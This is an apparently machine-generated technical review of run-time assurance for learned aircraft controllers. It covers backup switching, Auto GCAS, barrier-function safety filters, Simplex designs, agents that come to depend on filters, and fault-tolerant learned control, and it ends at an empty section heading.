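The backups in the standard's examples vary. In one, an autopilot that continues to learn in flight is backed up by an automatic recovery function and a pilot who can also disengage it. In another, ALAADy, a German Aerospace Center study of low-altitude cargo drones, the system ends the flight if the aircraft crosses a virtual boundary, so that it doesn't fly over a populated area. NASA has flown a related design on small uncrewed aircraft, in which safety functions run independently of the unassured autopilot and contingency manoeuvres can start automatically or through the pilot (Ancel, 2024).

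### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in service on US Air Force F-16 fighters since 2014, has the same structure but no learned agent. The pilot is the untrusted function, and an automatic recovery manoeuvre is the backup. ASTM F3269-21 includes ground collision avoidance as an example.

Auto GCAS is meant to prevent accidents in which a working aircraft hits the ground because the pilot doesn't notice the danger or can't avoid it. Lyons, Ho and colleagues list spatial disorientation and loss of consciousness under high acceleration among the causes. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents.

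According to AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, the system uses satellite positioning and a digital terrain database to scan the ground around the aircraft's current and projected positions. If a collision is imminent, the system first prompts the pilot. If the pilot doesn't respond, it takes control at the last instant, steers the aircraft clear and returns control once the path is safe.

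Acting this late requires a violent manoeuvre. *Optimal Recovery Trajectories for Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto GCAS)* (Suplisson, 2015) describes it as extremely agile and very close to the ground. The system waits because an alert pilot should already have reacted by then. Test pilot Flynn told Aviation Today (2018) that extensive testing supported a timing of 1.5 seconds.

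The designers also had to keep the system from interfering with normal flying. The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* ranks avoiding the ground last of three main requirements, after not making matters worse and acting only when a collision is imminent. This order makes sense because pilots switch off a system that keeps interrupting them, and then lose its protection. An unexpected pull-up can also distract or disorient a pilot who was flying safely.

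F-16 test flights of Auto GCAS began in 2009, after nearly three decades of research, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Anti-collision software integrated into first F-35s seven years ahead of schedule* reports that the system had saved eight F-16 pilots by 2019. In December 2026, Tal Galaor, who heads Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, said it had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The F-35 has had the system since 2019, and Israel's F-16s are about to receive it. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the Navy will add it to two more aircraft types.

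This record is good evidence that an automatic takeover can work in service, but it doesn't give a failure rate because the totals leave out flight hours, needless activations and crashes that the system failed to prevent. It also covers flights by trained pilots, who seldom fly towards the ground by mistake. A learned agent with a flawed policy might approach the limit on every flight and depend on the backup far more often.

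Civil aircraft have been slower to adopt the technology. In 2018, Boeing and Airbus told Aviation Today that they had no near-term plans to use it on airliners. NASA has since designed a version that developers can tune for a small general aviation aeroplane. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA’s Expandable Vehicle Autonomy* (2025) evaluates how well this version prevents collisions separately from how prone it is to intervene needlessly, since a system could score well on either measure at the expense of the other.

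### A neural network steering on a taxiway

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes how Collins Aerospace applied the architecture to a learned component that steers an aircraft on the ground. According to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, Collins based the demonstration on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform. The network estimates the aircraft's position relative to the centreline from camera images, as does the network in NASA's study of runway tracking.

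Collins added three monitors that estimate the distance from the centreline with conventional algorithms. The preferred one adds up velocity measurements from satellite navigation. Another detects the painted line in camera images by its edges and pattern. The system uses the camera estimate when satellite navigation is unavailable or less accurate, and to reset the satellite-based position. If neither is available, an inertial monitor updates the best earlier estimate with acceleration measurements.

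The inertial monitor is a last resort because its errors grow quickly. After a minute, an acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² becomes a position error of 18 metres, while a velocity error of 0.1 m/s becomes 6 metres, and the vision monitor can correct it whenever the line is visible.

The system continually selects the monitor with the highest confidence. A separate contingency manager then commands normal speed, slow speed or a halt. Its choice depends on both where the aircraft is and where it would stop, which is the taxiing equivalent of checking the recoverable set. Suppose an aircraft is taxiing at 10 m/s, can brake at 2 m/s² and is heading 5 degrees away from the centreline. It would need 25 metres to stop and would drift 2.2 metres sideways while braking. At 5 m/s, it would need 6.25 metres and drift about half a metre.

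The slow command makes the aircraft easier to stop in time. It also allows time for the network's estimate to improve and the monitors' uncertainty to fall, which avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway. Collins used formal specifications to generate the software that selects the monitor and the speed command, along with a proof that the software meets those specifications.

The engineers used badly trained networks to provoke unsafe behaviour. They trained one only on morning images and ran it at 4 p.m., and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both cases the monitor intervened to maintain safety. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020) concludes that the architecture kept the system safe despite the network's defects.

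The published results are qualitative. They show that the monitors can contain a badly trained network in particular conditions, but they don't include the number of runs, missed interventions or needless stops. Taxiing is also a favourable case because the aircraft can usually stop. Cofer leaves harder problems for later work, including collision avoidance and deciding whether to abandon a landing or take-off. Cofer also questions whether monitors and backups can always be simpler to verify than the network they protect.

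### Late, needless and repeated switching

A monitor switches too late if its threshold is based on a stronger recovery than the backup can achieve. In the descent example, suppose the monitor switches at 87.5 metres above the floor, but ice or extra weight has cut the pull-up acceleration from 20 to 15 m/s². After the delay, the aircraft has 62.5 metres left, and it is still descending at 25 m/s when it reaches the floor. Designers therefore have to calculate the threshold for the weakest pull-up they expect from the backup in service.

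A larger margin reduces this risk but causes more needless takeovers, each of which carries some risk. If the monitor intervenes needlessly once in 100 flight hours and the backup's manoeuvre causes an accident once in 10,000 uses, needless takeovers alone would cause one accident per million flight hours. That rate is 1,000 times the FAA's limit for a catastrophic failure condition in a large airliner. Making only the smallest correction needed to keep the aircraft within safe limits can be less disruptive than a full takeover.

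The system can also alternate rapidly between the two controllers, which engineers call chattering. If the agent commands a descent and the backup commands a climb, an aircraft near the threshold may switch several times a second. Each switch can jolt the controls, and alternating between two controllers can cause instability even if each is stable on its own. Over a longer period, the aircraft may repeatedly dive and recover. The 2017 edition of the ASTM standard treats repeated recoveries in one mission as a possible sign that the complex function isn't working properly.

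### Shared sensors and phases with no simple safe action

A monitor offers little protection if it relies on the same faulty sensor as the agent. Suppose an altimeter reads 30 metres too high. The switching logic works as designed, but it acts on a reading of 87.5 metres when the aircraft is only 57.5 metres above the floor. After the half-second delay, 32.5 metres remain, and even with a perfect pull-up the aircraft passes through the floor at about 35 m/s.

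The monitor therefore needs an independent measurement or a check on its inputs that can detect the error. The Collins design partly provides this, because satellite and inertial data don't depend on the camera. Its vision monitor is less independent of the network, since glare or dirt on a lens could affect both. The pilot's disorientation doesn't affect Auto GCAS, but the system depends on an accurate position and terrain database.

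Some phases of flight have no single action that is always safe. During a take-off, the safe action changes from stopping to continuing as the aircraft gains speed. Suppose the runway is 2,000 metres long and the aircraft accelerates at 2 m/s² and brakes at 3 m/s². To reach speed $v$ and then stop, it needs

$$\frac{v^2}{2 \times 2} + \frac{v^2}{2 \times 3} = \frac{5v^2}{12} \text{ metres},$$

which equals the length of the runway at about 69 m/s. Above that speed, braking would send the aircraft off the end, so the backup has to continue the take-off. If the speed reading is wrong near this point, the system may choose the wrong action. It may also have no safe option if the aircraft can no longer stop and is too badly damaged to climb.

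Landing is also difficult because the aircraft has to approach the ground, so a fixed minimum altitude can't separate a good landing from a dangerous descent. The monitor needs limits on speed, descent rate and position that change throughout the approach. The usual backup is a go-around, but jet engines take several seconds to reach full thrust, and an aircraft short of fuel may not be able to make another attempt.

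F3269-21 allows several recovery functions for such cases. The safety monitor must then give the switch one clear selection, even when monitors recommend different actions. Nagarajan and colleagues say this selection problem needs more research.

### Returning control to the agent

The 2017 edition of the standard distinguishes temporary recovery, after which the complex function resumes control, from terminal recovery, which lasts until the flight ends. Auto GCAS normally performs a temporary recovery because the pilot can continue flying once the aircraft is clear of the ground. ALAADy performs a terminal recovery when it crosses its boundary.

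Before returning control to the agent, the system should check more than whether the aircraft is back inside the trigger threshold. In the descent example, the threshold depends on the descent rate, $v$. Once the backup has levelled the aircraft, $v$ is zero, so the formula would allow the agent to resume control just above the floor. If the cause of the dive is still present, the agent will start another.

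Designers can prevent rapid switching between the agent and the backup by setting a stricter limit for returning control to the agent than for taking it away, a technique called hysteresis. For example, the backup might take over at 87.5 metres but return control only after the aircraft has flown level above 150 metres for ten seconds. The wait also gives the system time to check that the sensors agree and that any fault has cleared.

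How long the agent should stay disconnected depends partly on why the backup controller took over. After a brief gust, the agent may be able to resume within seconds. If it misread an unfamiliar scene, it could still choose the wrong action even when the aircraft is in a safe position. Collins added another monitor for this, which tests whether the network's input resembles its training data, and the system uses the result to recover from a temporary slow or halt command. This check is useful but weak on its own, because a network can also make mistakes on familiar images.

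As a further check, the agent can calculate commands while the backup flies. The monitor can test whether those commands would keep the aircraft in the recoverable set, but not send them to the actuators. An agent that uses a memory of earlier inputs also has to update it during this period, or its first commands after the handover will reflect an old situation. To avoid a jolt, the system can move gradually from the backup's last command to the agent's, provided every command in between is safe.

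Designers can also limit the number of recoveries. For example, the backup might keep control until landing after its third takeover in a flight. It would then have to navigate and land as well as pull up or hold a heading, which makes it more complex and harder to verify.

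## Correcting unsafe actions without removing the agent from control

A backup controller that takes over completely stops the agent's useful work along with its mistake. An action filter between the agent and the actuators intervenes less, passing safe commands unchanged and replacing an unsafe command with the nearest safe one. For example, if an agent flying to a waypoint descends too fast, the filter can slow the descent without changing the heading or forward speed.

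### How a control barrier function limits a command

The designer first defines safety with a function $h(x)$ of the aircraft's state. It is positive inside the limits, zero at the limit and negative beyond it, so the safe set contains all states with $h(x) \ge 0$. For a minimum altitude, $h$ can simply be the height above the floor. A filter that waited until $h$ reached zero would act too late, so it restricts how fast $h$ may fall:

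$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h.$$

The designer chooses the rate $\alpha$. Far from the limit, $h$ may fall quickly, and at the limit it may not fall at all. If some command can always satisfy this condition, $h$ is a control barrier function. On each cycle, the filter takes the agent's command $a$ and finds

$$u = \arg\min_{v} \lVert v - a \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dh}{dt}(x, v) \ge -\alpha h(x).$$

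Suppose an aircraft is 20 metres above its floor and $\alpha$ is 0.5 per second. It may descend at no more than 0.5 × 20 = 10 m/s. A requested descent of 8 m/s passes unchanged, while a request for 15 m/s is reduced to 10 m/s. If the agent keeps requesting 15 m/s, the limit tightens as the aircraft sinks, so in theory the aircraft never reaches the floor. After two seconds it is 7.4 metres above the floor and may descend at up to 3.7 m/s, and after four seconds it is 2.7 metres above and may descend at up to 1.4 m/s.

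With a single limit and a command that directly sets the velocity, the filter doesn't need to search for the answer. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, use this formula for an unsafe command:

$$u = a + \frac{-\alpha h - \nabla h \cdot a}{\lVert \nabla h \rVert^2}\,\nabla h,$$

where $\nabla h$ points in the direction in which $h$ grows fastest. For an aircraft that requests 40 m/s forward and 15 m/s down, $\nabla h$ points straight up, so the filter adds 5 m/s upwards and leaves the forward speed at 40.

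### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee holds only if the model correctly predicts the effect of each command. Suppose the aircraft flies into a downdraught of 4 m/s that the model leaves out. The filter still permits a descent rate of $\alpha h$ through the air, but the aircraft sinks 4 m/s faster. It passes through the floor and settles 4 / 0.5 = 8 metres below it, where the filter's corrective climb balances the downdraught. The designer can prevent this by subtracting the largest expected downdraught from the permitted descent rate, but this also restricts the agent in calm air. Damage or ice can also make the model's predictions wrong by weakening the aircraft's response to commands.

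The state estimate must also be accurate. If the altimeter reads 10 metres too high, the filter levels the aircraft 10 metres below the floor and does not detect the violation, because the value of $h$ it computes stays positive.

The simple height limit also ignores actuator limits. At 20 metres it permits a descent of 10 m/s, but an aircraft that can slow its descent by only 2 m/s² needs 25 metres to stop descending and would cross the floor at about 4.5 m/s. A better $h$ subtracts the stopping distance from the height. *Barrier Function Overrides For Non-Convex Fixed Wing Flight Control and Self-Driving Cars* (2025) constructs a function for a fixed-wing aircraft with limited thrust, bank angle and load factor (the ratio of lift to weight). The function covers stalling and excessive speed as well as the altitude floor.

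Finally, a safe command must exist on every cycle. Suppose the aircraft is 6 metres above its floor, so it may descend at no more than 3 m/s. Another aircraft above it is descending at 6 m/s, and only 4 metres remain before the two are too close. With the same $\alpha$, the gap may shrink by at most 2 m/s, so the lower aircraft must descend at 4 m/s or more. No command satisfies both limits. The designer has to rule out such conflicts in advance or specify which limit to relax.

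The filter also has to finish each check on time. At fifty checks a second, an aircraft descending at 10 m/s loses only 0.2 metres between checks. If the processor stalls for two seconds and the actuators hold the last command, the aircraft uses up its whole 20-metre margin.

### Flight tests on a modified F-16

In September 2024, engineers flew a filter called Guardrails on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified for testing flight software. A human pilot took the place of the learned agent and tried to break the limits it enforced. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) write that they believe Guardrails was the first filter based on control barrier functions to fly on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft.

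To allow for limited actuators, Guardrails predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, from its current state. It uses the smallest safety margin along that path as $h$, which keeps the aircraft within the recoverable set. It then blends the pilot's command $a$ with the backup's command $u_b$:

$$u = (1 - \lambda)\,a + \lambda u_b, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,h)}.$$

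The setting $\beta$ determines how close to the limit the backup's influence becomes strong. If the pilot requests a descent of 15 m/s, the backup commands level flight, and $\lambda$ is 0.6, the blended command is a descent of 6 m/s. Blending takes less computation than finding the nearest safe command, but it starts altering commands before they become unsafe.

Guardrails completed all 14 test points in five flights. It kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet in the altitude test, and the pilot always retained some control. It also held the aircraft inside a virtual boundary while the pilot tried to roll towards it.

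The tests exposed mild forms of two weaknesses described above. The filter restricted the commanded load factor to between 0.2 and 4 g, but the measured value briefly exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g because the model simplified how the real actuators behaved. When the pilot kept pushing towards the altitude floor, the aircraft bobbed gently up and down as $\lambda$ rose and fell. Giving the backup more control would reduce this motion but leave the pilot with less. The tests show that a filter can work on a fast aircraft, but 14 test points are far too few to estimate a failure rate.

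### Sending the constraint back to the agent

A filter can keep an aircraft safe but prevent it from completing its task. If an agent steers a drone straight at a wide building, the filter may remove the forward part of every command and leave the drone hovering in front of the wall. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) lists such unwanted resting points among the possible side effects of filters, along with endless loops and paths that drift away without bound. Its method tunes the controller and the filter together, which removed some of the resting points in simulated obstacle avoidance. The method covers linear systems with linear controllers, so it does not apply directly to a neural network.

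Another approach tells the agent which limit its command would break and lets it plan again. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) develops this for self-driving road vehicles. It builds on Perception Simplex, an earlier design that adds a verified obstacle detector to a learned driving system. The detector uses simple geometry and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. It is certain to find an obstacle at distance $x$ if the obstacle's height is at least $kx + b$, where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the algorithm. This bound gives a maximum speed at which the vehicle can still stop in time. If the learned system misses a dangerous obstacle, the safety layer brings the vehicle to a full stop.

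Synergistic Simplex gives the learned system a second chance before the stop:

1. The learned system proposes an action, and the safety layer executes it if it passes the safety check.
2. Otherwise the safety layer returns the violated constraint, such as the position of the missed obstacle, and the learned system computes a new action.
3. If the new action passes the check, the vehicle executes it. If not, the safety layer uses its own verified action.

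The proof assumes that the check never approves an unsafe action, although it may reject safe ones. It also assumes that the vehicle starts in a region where the safety layer always has a verified action that keeps it there, and that the safety software runs under the conditions for which its developers verified it. The algorithm returns the first or second proposal only if that proposal has passed the check. Otherwise it returns the verified action, which is safe by assumption. The returned action is therefore safe however badly the learned system performs.

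This proof covers a single decision. An approved action could be safe now but move the vehicle to a state with no verified action, so the check must also require the next state to be recoverable. The proof also omits the time the second computation takes, which the designer must add to the switching delay when setting the safety margin.

### When the safety layer may use a learned output

Perception Simplex often stops for obstacles that aren't in the vehicle's path, so Bansal and colleagues relax the usual rule against using unverified data in the safety layer. The safety layer could then use a learned lane detector to identify which obstacles to ignore.

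To decide which outputs are acceptable, they draw the software as a graph whose arrows show where a fault in one function can spread. Everything depends on how the function supplying the output is connected to the one that the safety layer protects, here the learned obstacle detector:

- **No path in either direction:** the safety layer may use the output. Lane detection qualifies because it neither feeds the obstacle detector nor depends on it.
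- **A path into the obstacle detector:** the safety layer may not use the output. A fault in shared image processing, for example, could disable the detector and its safeguard together.
- **A path out of the obstacle detector:** the connection would create a loop, which the analysis doesn't cover, so the design excludes it.

Using lane detection preserves the original guarantee, which covers faults in obstacle detection alone. It does add risk when both learned functions fail. Let $f_1$ be the probability that a lane fault corrupts the driving plan, $f_2$ the same probability for an obstacle-detection fault, and $f_3$ the probability that a lane fault misleads the safety layer. When both functions are faulty, the plan fails with probability

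$$f_1 \;\text{(Perception Simplex)}, \qquad f_1 + f_2f_3 - f_1f_2f_3 \;\text{(Synergistic Simplex)}, \qquad f_1 + f_2 - f_1f_2 \;\text{(no safety layer)}.$$

If all three values are 0.5, these probabilities are 50%, 62.5% and 75%.

"Independent" here means only that neither function feeds the other. In the tested system, one network detects both lanes and obstacles from the same camera and lidar data, so glare could corrupt both outputs at once. The analysis's guarantee does not cover that case. An aircraft designer who used a learned runway detector to decide which obstacles to ignore would have to estimate how often both functions fail together.

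### Tests on simulated road vehicles

Bansal and colleagues tested the use of lane data in the CARLA driving simulator, running each design ten times in each scenario. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the learned system's actions on an empty road and replayed them with a parked obstacle present.

When the obstacle was in the vehicle's own lane, the learned system crashed in every run when used alone. Perception Simplex and Synergistic Simplex avoided every crash by stopping the vehicle, so they never completed the route. When the obstacle was in a neighbouring lane, no system crashed. The learned system completed all ten runs, Synergistic Simplex completed seven, and Perception Simplex completed one. In most Synergistic Simplex runs, lane data allowed the safety layer to release the throttle instead of braking hard.

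The researchers tested recomputation in another simulator, nuPlan, because the network used in CARLA could not accept new constraints. The vehicle completed 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its lane. In those runs the planner began changing lanes before the vehicle reached the braking zone, so the benefit depends on how early the planner responds.

No test combined the two connections. All the tests used stationary obstacles and working sensors, and the collision results come from only a few runs. With no crashes in ten runs, the true crash rate in that scenario could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. An aircraft faces moving traffic and usually can't stop, so the designer would need a different detector and a different verified action.

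### Filtering compared with full switching

A filter may have to intervene earlier than a switch does. The aircraft in the earlier switching example descends at 50 m/s and can pull up at 20 m/s², so, ignoring delays, it can begin a full pull-up as late as 62.5 metres above the floor. The simple height filter requires the aircraft to slow down at a rate of $\alpha v$, so $\alpha$ can be at most 20 / 50 = 0.4 per second. At that value, the filter begins to restrict the descent at 50 / 0.4 = 125 metres, twice as high. But the pull-up becomes gentler as the aircraft nears the floor, and the agent keeps control of everything else. A function $h$ based on stopping distance can let the filter intervene later.

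The two designs also need different evidence. *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) examines a neural controller with a filter as part of an argument for military airworthiness. For a switching design, developers have to justify the monitor, the backup controller and the switching decision. For a filter, they have to show that each barrier function correctly represents its safety limit, using evidence about the aircraft's dynamics, the largest disturbances, system delays and unusual cases. They also have to show mathematically that the filter can satisfy all the limits together. This gets harder with every added limit, whereas a switching system can often use one recovery manoeuvre for several hazards. A blended filter such as Guardrails also needs a verified backup.

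Filters and switches also respond differently to sensor faults. While a filter is active, errors in the state estimate directly affect the commands. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, a one-metre jump in measured height changes the permitted descent rate by 0.5 m/s. Small errors do not affect a switch until the aircraft is near the switching threshold, where they can trigger a full takeover or delay one. After a takeover, a backup that uses separate sensors does not depend on the faulty data. With a filter, the agent stays in control and may still be using that data to choose its commands.

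*Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) simulates about 65 delivery drones at a time on crossing and merging routes. A learned policy on each drone chose whether it should slow down, hold its speed or speed up, aiming to keep it at least 100 metres from the others. Zongo and Wei corrupted the satellite-navigation data by up to 60 metres in position and 2 m/s in speed, always in the direction that best hid the danger.

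The researchers calculated the most dangerous traffic situation that could be true given the corrupted data, and used it in two filters. The action filter checked the policy's commands against that situation. The observation filter gave the situation to the policy as its input and executed whatever the policy chose. The action filter made almost no difference, but the observation filter cut near mid-air collisions (passes within 100 metres) from an average of 0.24 per simulation run to 0.02.

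Zongo and Wei attribute the poor result to the filter's short horizon. The filter predicted only one second ahead, while the policy had learned to resolve encounters over many steps, and the filter's corrections interrupted those manoeuvres. It also assumed that the other drone would hold its speed. Conflicting limits don't explain the result, because an action that met the filter's condition almost always existed. The policy had never trained with the filter, and its three possible actions left little room for small corrections, so a better-matched filter might help more.

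The observation filter has drawbacks too. When navigation was working perfectly, it raised the collision figure from 0.02 to 0.08 because it made the policy react to dangers that weren't there. It also can't guarantee safety, because the outcome depends entirely on how the policy responds. An action filter can offer a proof that doesn't depend on the policy, but this experiment shows that the proof offers little protection if the model behind it leaves out what makes the situation dangerous.

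### Whether the agent comes to depend on the filter

An agent trained with a filter may never experience the results of its own unsafe commands, so it has little reason to stop issuing them. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents and tested them with and without their safeguard to see whether they had come to depend on it (*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*). The docking results below come from simulated spacecraft whose safeguard switched to a backup controller. The navigation results come from Yang and colleagues, who used a barrier-function filter on a simulated robot moving among obstacles in two dimensions.

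| Task and training | Success with safeguard | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| 2D docking, no penalty for interventions | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking, with penalty | 73% | 46% |
| 3D docking, with penalty | 89% | 92% |
| Navigation, filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Navigation, filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

Agents often, but not always, came to depend on the filter. In the study by Hamilton and colleagues, this varied with the random seed used in training, and agents balancing a pendulum showed no dependence. Penalising interventions made dependence less likely. An agent trained with neither a filter nor a safety reward succeeded in 51.4% of navigation tests, more than the agent trained only with a filter managed on its own. An agent trained with only a safety reward succeeded in 91.9%, which suggests that it learned from the reward most of what it needed to navigate safely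 alone.

Leaving the filter out of training causes a different problem, because the agent can keep proposing unsafe actions after the filter is added. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained four-legged robots to play a game in which each tries to reach the other's end of a small field without falling, leaving the field or causing a collision. Adding a filter to finished policies raised the share of games without a safety violation by up to 22.4 percentage points, but the policies still proposed unsafe moves and their win rates changed by at most 7.4 points. In a second version with separate attackers and defenders, adding the filter cut the win rate of the best of these policies from 68.1% to 46.0%. Policies trained with the filter won 76.5% of games in the first version and 77.5% in the second.

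These robots used a learned filter, and even the policies trained with it broke a safety rule in about a tenth of the simulated games. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that filtering need not reduce performance in the long run. The proof applies only to a filter that prevents every violation and never restricts the agent more than necessary, and real filters fall short of both conditions.

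*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) recommends training with the filter in place and penalising the agent for each correction, so that it learns to work with the filter without relying on it. This seems the best approach for aircraft too, although tests on docking, navigation and walking robots can't show how large the effect would be in flight. The agent should also pass tests with the filter switched off, because a failed sensor or processor could disable the filter in service. With the filter off in the navigation task, the agent trained only with a filter failed 61.3% of the time, compared with 7.3% for the agent that also had a safety reward. If a filter were unavailable on one flight in 10,000, those rates would produce a failure on about one flight in 16,000 for the first agent and one in 137,000 for the second. A safety analysis that treated the agent and its filter as two independent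 layers of protection would not account for this difference.

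## Learned controllers that adapt to damaged actuators

Filters and backup controllers depend on a model of how the aircraft responds to commands. A broken propeller or a jammed rudder changes that response and puts the agent in a situation that ordinary training doesn't cover. Fault-tolerant control adjusts the commands to suit the actuators that still work. A learned controller can do this if it has been trained on damaged aircraft and has some way to identify the fault.

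### Modelling the damage

Engineers usually describe a damaged actuator with two numbers. If $u_i$ is the command to actuator $i$, the actuator delivers

$$\tilde{u}_i = \lambda_i u_i + \beta_i.$$

A healthy actuator has $\lambda_i = 1$ and $\beta_i = 0$. Wear or a chipped propeller lowers $\lambda_i$, which engineers call loss of effectiveness. A bias $\beta_i$ adds a constant error, such as when a control surface always sits two degrees too high. For a stuck surface, $\lambda_i$ is 0 and $\beta_i$ is the deflection at which it jammed. For a propeller that has broken off, both are 0.

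The remedy depends on the kind of fault. If a motor delivers half of what the controller commands, the controller can command twice as much, provided the motor has enough capacity left. A stuck rudder does not respond to commands, so the other surfaces have to counteract the yaw it causes and take over yaw control.

### Diagnosing the fault or inferring it

With explicit diagnosis, a separate program estimates $\lambda$ and $\beta$ and passes them to the policy as extra inputs. With implicit adaptation, a network called an encoder condenses the recent states $x$ and actions $a$ into a short list of numbers $z$, and the policy uses those:

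$$a_t = \pi(\hat{x}_t, \hat{\lambda}_t, \hat{\beta}_t) \;\text{(explicit)}, \qquad a_t = \pi(\hat{x}_t, z_t), \quad z_t = e(x_{t-k}, a_{t-k}, \dots, x_t) \;\text{(implicit)}.$$

For example, if a drone commands equal thrust from all its motors and keeps rolling to the right, that recent history is evidence that a motor on the right is weak. Nobody has to define in advance what each number in $z$ means, so the method is flexible, but $z$ is harder to check than a diagnosis such as "rudder stuck at 10 degrees".

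Explicit and implicit policies are trained in similar ways. The simulator draws a random fault for each practice flight, and the policy learns by trial and error to fly with it. The simulator gives an explicit policy the true fault values. An implicit policy doesn't receive them, so its encoder has to learn to extract the relevant information from the flight history. Domain randomisation is a simpler method that also draws random faults but gives the policy neither a diagnosis nor an encoder. The policy therefore has to find one way of flying that works tolerably with every fault, which tends to make it cautious.

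An explicit policy also needs a diagnostic program that works on real aircraft. *A Unified Statistical Framework for Multicopter Propeller Damage Diagnosis* (2026) used outdoor flights to develop one. Its 8.65-kilogram, six-rotor drone flew in wind with 2 to 10 millimetres clipped from a propeller's tips. *A Machine Learning Framework for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Severity Prediction* (2026) tested the removal of 5% to 20% of the blade on one rotor at a time.

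### Fixed-wing policies that receive a fault description

Marquis and Farhood (2026), in *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a small fixed-wing drone with a stuck rudder or a stuck aileron (a wing surface that rolls the aircraft). They described the fault with six numbers, two for each of the three surfaces, which gave whether the surface was stuck and at what fraction of its full deflection. In training, surfaces stuck at 0, 25% or 50% of full deflection in either direction, either from the start of the flight or partway through.

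The researchers compared two ways of using this description. The simpler policy took the six numbers as extra inputs. The other used a hypernetwork, a small second network that uses the six numbers to adjust the main network's internal calculations. One version, FiLM, rescales and shifts the values inside the main network, and another, LoRA, adds corrections to its weights. The hypernetwork is meant to keep lessons learned with a stuck rudder from overwriting those learned with a stuck aileron.

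Each policy flew 1,000 simulated flights per test set. The researchers also tested the policies on a fault not used in training, in which a control surface moved erratically for one to ten seconds. The table shows the distance from the planned path for rudder faults.

| Policy | Stuck rudder, average peak | Stuck rudder, worst | Erratic rudder, average peak | Erratic rudder, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
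| Extra inputs | 11.6 m | 36.8 m | 79.4 m | 159.9 m |
| Hypernetwork, FiLM | 9.6 m | 21.3 m | 18.7 m | 26.7 m |
| Hypernetwork, LoRA | 9.7 m | 21.6 m | 20.1 m | 29.9 m |

All the policies received a correct fault description throughout, so the 160-metre error came from the policy, not a bad diagnosis. The hypernetworks did much better, but their performance was sensitive to design choices. Reducing the size of LoRA's corrections from 64 to 48 components raised the peak error to more than 150 metres when the rudder was erratic. Marquis and Farhood have not yet tested the policies in flight.

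### Estimating faults that change over time

Wafi (2026), in *Learning-Oriented Fault-Tolerant Control for UAVs with Time-Varying Fault Estimation*, adds the diagnostic program. On a simulated quadcopter, an observer (a model that runs alongside the aircraft) predicts the altitude and attitude measurements $\hat{y}_k$ at each step $k$. It then corrects its fault estimate in proportion to the prediction error:

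$$\hat{\beta}_{k+1} = \hat{\beta}_k + L\,(y_k - \hat{y}_k).$$

A brief error changes the fault estimate $\hat{\beta}$ only slightly, while a lasting error keeps changing it until the estimate accounts for the error. The system then subtracts $\hat{\beta}$ from the command, so only the difference between the true and estimated fault still affects the aircraft.

Wafi tested three scenarios. In one, all four control channels (total thrust, roll, pitch and yaw) lost half their effectiveness at once and acquired a bias. In another, four milder faults occurred ten seconds apart. The third combined two actuator faults with two sensor faults. Plots show the drone continuing to follow its commands in all three scenarios, but no error figures accompany them. Flight tests are planned.

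The learned policy contributes little to this fault tolerance, because the observer and the subtraction, both conventional, do the adapting. The policy was trained only on yaw and without any faults, and Wafi then applied it to roll and pitch as well.

### Inferring the fault from one second of flight

*Reinforcement Learning-based Fault-Tolerant Control for Quadrotor with Online Transformer Adaptation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used the implicit method on a simulated 27-gram quadcopter that had to hover with one weak motor. The motor lost 10% to 20% of its speed. Because thrust rises with the square of speed, it lost 19% to 36% of its thrust.

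Training had two stages. In the first, a "teacher" encoder condensed the drone's true physical properties into $z$ while the policy learned to use $z$. In the second, the researchers froze the encoder and policy and trained a transformer, a network designed for sequences, to reproduce the teacher's $z$ from the last second of states and actions. The transformer replaces the teacher in use, so the drone does not need to measure the fault directly.

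In 100 tests, the learned controller succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 86% when it used an older type of encoder and 53% for a conventional controller with no fault handling. The drone's typical position error was 0.129 metres, about twice the 0.063 metres of a healthy drone. The learned controller also succeeded in 91% of tests on a heavier drone and 96% on a lighter one, neither of which it had trained on. However, the success criterion was lenient, because a drone only had to stay within 0.17 metres of its target for one second.

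The policy adds a correction to the command from the drone's conventional controller, and Kim and colleagues capped that correction at 20%. If a motor reaches 80% of its commanded speed, a 20% increase brings it to 96% of the intended speed and 92% of the intended thrust, and the conventional controller has to supply the rest. The cap limits the harm a bad correction can do, but it also limits the size of the fault the policy can offset.

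### Flying with a weak rotor

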